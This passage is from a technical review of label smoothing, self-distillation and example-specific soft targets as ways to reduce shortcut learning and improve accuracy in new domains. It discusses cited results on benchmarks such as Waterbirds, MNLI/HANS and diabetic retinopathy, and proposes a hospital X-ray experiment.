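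Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Generalizing Few Data to Unseen Domains Flexibly Based on Label Smoothing*, combined smoothing with a way of generating new training examples. For an example with features z′, their method looks for nearby features z that make

smoothed loss(z) − (γ/2) · ‖z − z′‖²

as large as possible. The first term favours features that the network finds difficult, and the second keeps them close to the original. A larger γ allows smaller changes, while α affects the direction of the change. The network then trains on both the original and the altered examples. Wang and colleagues report that this worked better than the alternatives on small datasets of anomalies, such as faults in industrial products. But the network also had extra training examples, so the result can't show how much smoothing contributed, and "unseen domains" here refers partly to variations generated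 from the training data.

Smoothed text classifiers sometimes did worse on a new dataset. *In and Out-of-Domain Text Adversarial Robustness via Label Smoothing* (Yang, Dan and colleagues, 2022) tested BERT and a smaller version, DistilBERT, after training them on a different dataset with the same labels. The smoothing used α = 0.45, well above the common choice of 0.1.

| Training data → test data | BERT, standard | BERT, smoothed | DistilBERT, standard | DistilBERT, smoothed |
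|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews → other film reviews | 90.7% | 91.1% | 88.2% | 89.0% |
| Film reviews → Yelp reviews | 92.5% | 92.4% | 91.7% | 91.1% |
| Sentence pairs (SNLI) → other sentence pairs (MNLI) | 73.4% | 72.1% | 65.4% | 62.1% |

Smoothing did worst on the sentence pairs, where the shift was largest. On new pairs from SNLI itself, BERT's accuracy was 89.6% without smoothing and 89.2% with it. Each test used at most about 1,000 examples, so differences of about a point could be due to chance, but DistilBERT's drop of 3.3 points is less likely to be.

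Yang and colleagues focused mainly on another kind of altered input, in which an attacker replaces words with near-synonyms to cause a mistake. Smoothing usually made these attacks less successful, including on new datasets, but by how much depended on the attack. On Yelp reviews, it cut the success rate of an attack that uses BERT's gradients from 93.6% to 36.2%, while the success rate of an attack that only queries the network fell from 99.3% to 92.9%. Smoothing may therefore have made the gradients less useful to an attacker without making BERT much less sensitive to the words themselves.

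Yuan and colleagues' finding that smoothing did not help language models comes from a set of tests called BOSS. According to *Robustness in Large Language Models* (2025), BOSS covers five tasks, including detecting toxic comments and answering questions about a passage. Each task has one large dataset like the training data and three that differ from it. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* reports the finding without giving figures, so smoothing may still have caused a small gain or loss. In the same experiments, combining several models brought only a limited improvement.

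### Other reasons for a gain

Where smoothing does raise accuracy in a new domain, wrong labels in the training data may be part of the reason. Qiao and Low (2024), in *Understanding Domain Generalization*, explain how such labels make a network more likely to rely on shortcuts. Suppose a shortcut matches the true label in 900 of 1,000 training pictures, while the core feature matches it in all of them. If every recorded label is correct, a network that uses the core feature has nothing to memorise, while one that uses the shortcut has to memorise the 100 exceptions.

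Now suppose 10% of the recorded labels are wrong, at random. The network that uses the core feature has to memorise those 100 pictures. The network that uses the shortcut has to memorise 180: 90 exceptions with correct labels, and 90 ordinary pictures with wrong ones. The core feature's advantage has shrunk from 100 pictures to 80. With n pictures, a shortcut that is right in a share γ of them, and a share η of wrong labels, the advantage is

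n(1 − γ)(1 − 2η).

Qiao and Low study linear classifiers with many more features than training examples. As in Puli and colleagues' model, training favours small weights, and memorising a picture adds to them. Qiao and Low prove that, with high probability, the classifier relies on the shortcut instead of the core feature if doing so reduces the squared weight by at least the formula above multiplied by the average squared weight needed to memorise one picture. This threshold falls with more wrong labels and rises with more data.

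Wrong labels also greatly reduced accuracy in their experiments. Adding 10% label noise to the training data cut standard training's worst-group accuracy from 86.7% to 61.4% on Waterbirds and from 88.1% to 63.1% on CelebA.

There is some reason to think smoothing limits this kind of damage. According to the theory in *An Investigation of how Label Smoothing Affects Generalization*, if the test labels are correct, test loss is lowest when the soft target for the recorded class equals the share of correct labels in training. With 10% wrong labels, that target is 0.9, which means an α of 0.2 for two classes or 0.11 for ten. Experiments on handwritten digits and CIFAR-10 agreed with the theory, but they measured loss on images from the same source as the training data, and a lower loss does not necessarily mean fewer mistakes or less use of a shortcut.

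A method that resists wrong labels may still do worse than standard training in a new domain. Qiao and Low found that IRM was much better than standard training at ignoring wrong labels on coloured digits, but it rarely did as well as standard training on PACS, TerraIncognita and two similar datasets with added label errors. Mixup did best on those four datasets, but with 10% wrong labels it had lower worst-group accuracy than standard training on both Waterbirds and CelebA. So a method can do better in new domains and worse on the groups where a shortcut fails. Qiao and Low did not test label smoothing, and they chose their networks using data from the test distribution, so results might differ in an unseen domain, such as a new hospital.

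Better calibration can look like better generalisation if researchers measure loss instead of accuracy. Suppose two networks are both right on 80% of X-rays at a new hospital, but one always gives its chosen diagnosis a probability of 0.99 and the other 0.95. Their average losses on one-hot labels are 0.93 and 0.64. Chen and colleagues measured accuracy, so calibration alone can't explain their result. Calibration can still affect which X-rays a hospital flags if it uses a fixed probability threshold. At α = 0.1, the soft target for pneumonia on a healthy X-ray is 0.05, so a threshold of 0.04 could flag nearly every patient. The hospital should set the threshold separately for each network, so that both detect the same share of pneumonia cases in its validation data.

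Unequal tuning is less likely to explain Chen and colleagues' gains, since every method had the same 20 random trials. It remains a serious possibility for the worst-group accuracy results, where the two CelebA baselines differ by 32 points, about ten times the gain from smoothing on TerraIncognita.

### An experiment to separate the explanations

A hospital group could test these explanations with four training sets made from the same X-rays. It would start with X-rays whose labels two radiologists have checked, and erase any existing tokens. It would then make two versions by digitally adding a token that matches the diagnosis in 95% of the X-rays in one version and 50% in the other. At 50%, the token carries no information about the diagnosis, so using it wouldn't help a network predict the diagnosis. The group would make two copies of each version, one with the checked labels and one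 with 10% of the labels changed at random.

On each version, it would train about ten networks with standard training, ten with label smoothing and ten with one-hot labels and the score penalty. Every method would get the same number of tuning trials, and the group would choose all settings by the rehearsal method, without looking at the hospital it has held out. It would then measure three things:

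- **Changed diagnoses:** the share of new X-rays whose diagnosis changes when the token is added or removed.
- **Worst-group accuracy:** accuracy in the worst of the four combinations of token and diagnosis.
- **Accuracy at the held-out hospital:** measured on X-rays where the token matches the diagnosis in only 5% of cases, and again with every token erased.

The explanations predict different patterns:

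| Reason for the gain from smoothing | Token matches 95% or 50% in training | Checked or altered labels | Diagnoses that change with the token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less use of the token | Larger gain at 95% | Gain with both | Fewer with both |
| Less harm from wrong labels | Gain possible at both | Gain mainly with altered labels | Fewer mainly with altered labels |
| Better recognition in general | Similar gain at both | Gain with both | Little change |

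The second explanation overlaps with the first, since Qiao and Low's argument implies that wrong labels increase the use of a shortcut. The experiment therefore needs a version with checked labels. If smoothing still reduces the number of changed diagnoses in that version, protection against wrong labels can't be the whole reason.

Suppose that, with checked labels, smoothing raises accuracy at the held-out hospital from 72% to 78% when the token matched 95% of the training diagnoses, and from 84% to 86% when it matched 50%. The 2-point gain can't come from using the token less, because at 50% the token was uninformative in training. The gain at 95% is 4 points larger, and that difference probably does come from using the token less, especially if smoothing also makes fewer predicted diagnoses change when the token is changed. If the score penalty gives the same results, the hospital could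 use either method, and we wouldn't need Kudo's account of smoothing as compression to explain the benefit.

Adding or removing the token also gives more precise results than measuring accuracy on the worst group, because researchers can do it on every test picture, including those from the common combinations. With only 50 pictures in the worst group, an accuracy of 70% has a standard error of 6.5 points, so a 4-point gain on one network could easily be chance. With 1,000 pictures, a fall in changed diagnoses from 20% to 12% would be about five times its standard error, before allowing for differences between training runs.

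The accuracy with every token erased shows whether the token matters when the network moves to a new hospital. If smoothing reduces the number of changed diagnoses but doesn't raise this accuracy, the problem is probably another difference at the new site, such as the patients or the scanner. The group should then compare the pictures from the two hospitals before tuning α further.

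## Choosing soft targets that depend on the example or domain

Label smoothing gives every cow the same soft target, whatever ground it stands on, so the target contains no information about which feature to ignore. Other methods vary the target from one example to the next. The methods that most clearly reduce reliance on a shortcut get information about it from either a model that uses only the shortcut or a teacher network trained with group labels. An ordinary teacher lacks this information, and its soft targets can pass its own shortcuts on to the network trained on them.

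### Softening the examples that a shortcut can solve

Utama, Moosavi and Gurevych (2020), in *Mind the Trade-off*, developed confidence regularisation for language tasks. In MNLI, where the label for a pair of sentences is entailment (the second follows from the first), contradiction or neither, pairs that share most of their words are usually entailments, so word overlap can become a shortcut. The method has four steps:

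1. Train a small biased model on measures of word overlap alone. For each training pair, record β, the probability it gives the correct label.
2. Train an ordinary network, the teacher, on one-hot labels, and record its probabilities p(k) for each pair.
3. Soften these probabilities to q(k) = p(k)^(1 − β) / Σ p(i)^(1 − β).
4. Train a new network of the same design on the targets q.

The third step multiplies every gap between the teacher's scores by 1 − β. A pair with β = 0 keeps the teacher's probabilities, and one with β = 1 gets a uniform target. Suppose the teacher gives the correct label 0.98 and each of the other two 0.01 for these three pairs:

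| First sentence | Second sentence | Correct label | β | Target for correct label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The lawyer called the judge before lunch. | The lawyer called the judge. | entailment | 0.90 | 0.44 |
| The train left at noon. | Nobody could board it at one o'clock. | entailment | 0.20 | 0.95 |
| The judge was called by the lawyer. | The judge called the lawyer. | neither | 0.05 | 0.97 |

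Label smoothing with α = 0.1 would give the correct label 0.93 in all three examples. With targets that depend on the example, the first target is soft because word overlap already gives the right answer, and the third stays sharp because word overlap gives the wrong one. If 90% of high-overlap pairs are entailments, the best probability of "entailment" for a network that used only overlap would be about 0.40 under these targets, close to the 0.33 of a random guess. Under label smoothing it would be 0.84.

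However, a network trained with confidence regularisation has to detect word overlap to match a target of 0.44 for one entailment example and 0.95 for another, so the method is not a form of compression. A probe may therefore find this shortcut in the hidden layers even if the network's predictions rely on it less.

Utama and colleagues tested the method with BERT. On HANS, a test set where word overlap doesn't indicate entailment, accuracy rose from 61.1% to 69.1%, and on ordinary MNLI pairs it stayed at 84.3%. An alternative method, which gives less weight to pairs that the biased model can solve, reached 69.2% on HANS but lost 1.6 points on ordinary pairs. Training on the teacher's unsoftened probabilities, which requires no biased model, gave 64.4% on HANS, so the biased model accounts for only part of the gain.

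The method did less well at detecting duplicate questions from Quora. On test pairs with similar words but different meanings, accuracy rose only from 9.8% to 19.8%, and on true duplicates it fell from 96.9% to 91.0%. In the training data, β was above 0.8 for 53% of pairs, compared with 12% in MNLI, so most targets were close to uniform and the network learned little from them.

A hospital could easily have the same problem. If the scanner matches the diagnosis in 90% of X-rays, a biased model that uses only the scanner has β = 0.9 on all of those X-rays, and a teacher's probability of 0.99 for the correct diagnosis becomes 0.61 on them. The new network would tend to be less confident about typical patients than about exceptions, so low confidence would be a poor way to choose which X-rays a radiologist should check.

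### Estimating the strength of an unnamed shortcut

Confidence regularisation works only if somebody can name the shortcut and train a biased model on it. Du, Manjunatha and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Interpreting and Mitigating Shortcut Learning Behavior of NLU Models*, instead estimated a shortcut degree between 0 and 1 for each example. They combined two signs:

- One of the two words that most influence the prediction is among the 5% most strongly associated with a label. The association between word w and label y is p(w, y)·log(p(y | w)/p(y)).
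- The network relies on similar words after one pass through the data and at the end of training. This matters because networks tend to learn shortcuts early.

The shortcut degree replaces β in the softening formula. The new network then trains with a weight of 0.8 on the softened target and 0.2 on the one-hot label.

Both papers also used FEVER, where the task is to decide whether evidence supports a claim. In its balanced version, the same giveaway words appear in both supported and refuted claims.

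| Test accuracy | Utama and colleagues: standard | Softened | Du and colleagues: standard | Softened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 84.3% | 84.3% | 84.2% | 84.4% |
| HANS | 61.1% | 69.1% | 52.2% | 58.0% |
| FEVER | 85.8% | 86.4% | 85.1% | 85.5% |
| FEVER, balanced | 57.9% | 60.5% | 54.0% | 57.9% |

The baselines differ partly because Du and colleagues added extra layers to BERT, so only the gains within each paper are comparable.

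Shuffling the shortcut degrees among the training examples still raised accuracy on HANS to 55.3%, so more than half of that gain may come from softer targets in general. On a set of difficult MNLI pairs, however, shuffling lowered accuracy from 75.4% to 73.7%, while the correct degrees raised it to 77.1%.

They also created a shortcut by adding a rare quotation mark to some of the entailment pairs in training. When every test pair had the mark, an ordinary network classified all of them as entailments. A network trained on softened targets recognised 30% of the contradictions and 18% of the neutral pairs, so the mark still determined most of its predictions.

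*Mitigating Shortcuts in Language Models with Soft Label Encoding* (2023) also builds soft labels from a shortcut degree, but tests them only on MNLI and FEVER. Using the approach on hospital X-rays would go well beyond this evidence.

### Using a teacher's predictions

Self-distillation trains a network on the predictions of an earlier network of the same design. The usual target is

q = w·y + (1 − w)·softmax(z/T),

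where y is the one-hot label, z is the teacher's scores and T is a temperature that flattens the probabilities. As T grows without limit, the second part becomes uniform and the formula turns into label smoothing with α = 1 − w. Zhang and Sabuncu (2020), in *Self-Distillation as Instance-Specific Label Smoothing*, therefore treat self-distillation as smoothing with a different target for each example.

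They compared the two methods on CIFAR-100, small ImageNet pictures and bird species, choosing T so that both methods' targets gave the true class a probability of about 0.85 on average. Self-distillation was more accurate in every comparison and generally better calibrated. Since the targets were equally soft on average, the advantage probably came from how they varied between examples or among the wrong classes.

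None of these tests involved a shortcut or a new domain, and varying the soft targets by example could make a classifier rely more on a shortcut. A teacher that relies on the ground assigns a higher probability to "cow" for cows on grass than for cows on sand. Its targets are then softest for the exceptions, which is the opposite of what confidence regularisation does.

Zhang and Sabuncu's Beta smoothing, which needs less compute, is designed to do this. It draws random values b, gives the larger ones to the examples the network is most confident about, and uses b as the soft target for the true class and (1 − b)/(K − 1) for each other class. It beat label smoothing in all but one of their comparisons. However, a hospital worried that its classifier relies on features specific to its scanner has reason to avoid it.

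Distillation has raised accuracy in new domains, though. Wang, Chau and Li (2021), in *Embracing the Dark Knowledge*, trained a teacher and student of the same design on several source domains, with equal weight on the one-hot label and the teacher's prediction. They ignored the teacher whenever it was wrong. They also reduced an example's weight once the student's probability p for the true class passed a threshold η. Above η the weight is

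((1 + η − 2p)/(1 − η))²,

which reaches zero at p = (1 + η)/2 and stays there.

On digits from five sources, average accuracy in the held-out domain was 85.6% with standard training, 88.3% with distillation alone and 88.7% with distillation and the reduced weights. On PACS, the full method raised average accuracy from 79.5% to 82.0%. The paper's explanation is that a teacher that gives a cat some probability of being a tiger encourages the student to learn stripes and whiskers as well as triangular ears. But it doesn't report results for label smoothing, which added 1.4 points on PACS in a separate experiment by Chen and colleagues. Varying the soft targets between examples may therefore explain only part of the 2.5-point gain.

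A medical test comes from Galappathththige, Kuruppu and Khan (2023), in *Generalizing to Unseen Domains in Diabetic Retinopathy Classification*. The task is to grade damage from diabetes in photographs of the retina, and four collections of photographs serve as domains. The networks are vision transformers, whose final classifier can also take the output of an earlier block. At each training step, the method picks an earlier block at random and trains its predictions to match the final ones. Before comparing them, it mixes both sets of scores z with the one-hot label:

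r·z + (1 − r)·y, with r = r_max·t/N,

where t is the current step and N the total number of steps. At the start both mixtures equal the label, so this part of the loss is zero. The network's own predictions gain influence as training improves them.

| Average accuracy in unseen collections | Standard | Self-distillation, fixed temperature | Gradual softening |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT-Small | 62.9% | 62.2% | 65.5% |
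| T2T-14 | 65.0% | 63.4% | 65.5% |
| CvT-13 | 63.6% | 63.1% | 65.6% |

The paper reports 62.5% for standard training of T2T-14, but the four results behind that figure average 65.0%, so the gain for that network is 0.5 points instead of 3.0. Self-distillation with a fixed temperature did worse than standard training on all three networks.

Accuracy is also a weak measure here. In the largest collection, up to 74% of the photographs show no disease, so always answering "no disease" would score about as well as the best network, which reached 73.6%. When the task was to find tumours on tissue slides from five hospitals, gradual softening raised average accuracy at the held-out hospital from 94.9% to 95.7%. Galappaththige and colleagues don't compare their method with label smoothing or report worst-group accuracy, so it is unclear whether the method reduced the use of shortcuts.

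### How shortcuts pass from teacher to student

Distillation can raise a student's overall accuracy while lowering it on some groups, such as classes with few examples. *Teacher's pet* (Lukasik, Bhojanapalli and colleagues, 2021) traced this to the teacher's mistakes, which the student copied and amplified.

A student can learn to use the shortcut even when its teacher mostly avoids it. In *Debiased Distillation by Transplanting the Last Layer*, Lee and Lee (2023) trained teachers with group DRO, which concentrates on the worst-performing group, then distilled these teachers into smaller networks on data that still contained the shortcut.

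| Worst-group accuracy | Waterbirds | CelebA | CivilComments | MNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 90.8% | 90.7% | 78.9% | 78.8% |
| Small network, standard training | 33.8% | 44.1% | 57.5% | 14.1% |
| Half one-hot labels, half teacher | 67.9% | 62.0% | 69.1% | 46.2% |
| Teacher's predictions only | 84.9% | 84.4% | 74.0% | 51.0% |
| DeTT | 87.5% | 89.5% | 75.0% | 70.2% |

Removing the one-hot labels raised worst-group accuracy by about 5 to 22 points. A likely reason is that one-hot labels reward using the shortcut on common examples, while this teacher's predictions depend on it less. DeTT, the paper's own method, copies the teacher's final layer and trains the student to match that layer's inputs. It also gives 50 times the weight to examples that a biased model misclassifies.

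These are some of the largest gains from soft targets on any shortcut benchmark, but the teacher's training used group labels. The baseline is also far below the 85.5% that Idrissi and colleagues reached on Waterbirds by tuning standard training, so comparing the distilled networks with each other is more informative than comparing them with the baseline.

*Do Students Debias Like Teachers?* (Cheng, Agarwal and Amiri, 2025) used two image and two text datasets to test standard training and eight methods for reducing reliance on shortcuts. Students differed from their teachers by an average of 5.1 points on ordinary test data and 7.3 points where the shortcuts fail. Much of this may be due to size, because the students were usually smaller. Where the shortcuts fail, students differed by only 0.7 points from networks of the same size trained by the same method without a teacher. A teacher therefore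 seems to add little when the student's own training already targets the shortcut.

Larger teachers did not reliably produce better students. Better training data helped most, cutting the 7.3-point difference to 5.4. Distilling in stages through networks of intermediate size cut it to 5.9.

Newer distillation methods add information about shortcuts that an ordinary teacher lacks. *Using Early Readouts to Mediate Featural Bias in Distillation* (2023) adjusts the loss for each example when predictions from the student's early layers suggest it is relying on a shortcut, and reports higher worst-group and overall accuracy. *Adaptive Group Robust Ensemble Knowledge Distillation* (2024) combines several teachers and gives more weight to those that push the student in a different direction than a biased model would. A hospital with only one ordinary teacher should test whether that teacher relies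 on the scanner's token before training a student on its predictions.

### Smoothing the domain label instead

Environment Label Smoothing softens the label that records which domain an example came from. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2023) designed it for domain adversarial training, as described in *Free Lunch for Domain Adversarial Training*. In this method, a second network, the discriminator, learns to identify the domain from the main network's features. The main network learns to classify examples while making their domains harder for the discriminator to identify. If the discriminator becomes too confident, the training signal it sends back can fluctuate sharply or vanish.

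With M domains, the discriminator's target is γ for the correct domain and (1 − γ)/(M − 1) for each of the others. For example, with three hospitals and γ = 0.8, an X-ray from the first hospital has the domain target (0.8, 0.1, 0.1), and its diagnosis label stays one-hot.

For two domains S and T and a perfect discriminator, this has the same effect as blending the domains:

S′ = γS + (1 − γ)T and T′ = γT + (1 − γ)S.

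Training then reduces the difference between the blends S′ and T′. At γ = 1 this is ordinary adversarial training. At γ = 0.5 the blends are identical, so the discriminator has no influence. Values between 0.5 and 1 make the two distributions overlap more than in ordinary adversarial training, which makes training more stable.

Zhang and colleagues report that adding this smoothing to adversarial methods raised average accuracy on rotated digits from 52.1% to 62.1% and worst-group accuracy on CivilComments from 61.7% to 65.9%. It also outperformed plain adversarial training when the domain labels were random, so part of the benefit may not depend on knowing the domains.

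Environment Label Smoothing achieves these gains by helping the discriminator train the main network to hide the domain. This mechanism is different from the one Kudo suggests for class labels, so the gains do not support that suggestion.

Steadier adversarial training may not beat standard training either. In the retinopathy tests, DANN, a well-known adversarial method, averaged 60.7% without the smoothing, compared with 62.7% for standard training on the same kind of network. Hiding the domain can also do harm if pneumonia is more common at one hospital than another. Signs of pneumonia then help to identify the hospital, so training pushes the main network to suppress them.

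### Learning which classes resemble each other

Chhabra, Venkateswara and Li (2025), in *Label Smoothing++*, replace the uniform part of the soft target with one that the network learns for each class:

q = (1 − α)·y + α·C(y).

C(y) spreads probability over the wrong classes only. For example, "truck" might get a larger share than "frog" when the true class is "car". On CIFAR-100, a ResNet-18 scored 75.9% with one-hot labels, 77.3% with label smoothing and 79.3% with Label Smoothing++. The corresponding scores for a ResNet-50 on a 100-class version of ImageNet were 84.0%, 84.6% and 85.1%.

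All the paper's tests use data like the training data, so they provide no evidence about shortcuts or new domains. The formula gives little reason to expect a benefit in either case, because every image of a cow still gets the same target whatever the background. The learned similarities could even reflect a shortcut if, for example, the network confuses birds with aeroplanes because both appear against the sky. With only two classes, such as pneumonia and healthy lungs, C(y) has only one wrong class to choose from, so the method is the same as ordinary label smoothing with twice the α and offers no added benefit.

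### Matching the method to the available information

| What the hospital has | What to try first | Main caution |
|---|---|---|
| Group labels (diagnosis and scanner) | Balance the groups or use group DRO. For a smaller network, distil from the result without one-hot labels. | The student may still use the shortcut, so measure its worst-group accuracy too. |
| Domain labels (which hospital) | Compare standard training, label smoothing and self-distillation on held-out hospitals. | Environment Label Smoothing is useful only with adversarial training. |
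| A biased model (diagnosis from the scanner alone) | Confidence regularisation | The main evidence is from text, and the method needs enough exceptions to the shortcut. |
| None of these | Label smoothing or self-distillation, to improve accuracy. For text, also try a shortcut degree. | A gain in accuracy doesn't show that the network has stopped using the shortcut. |
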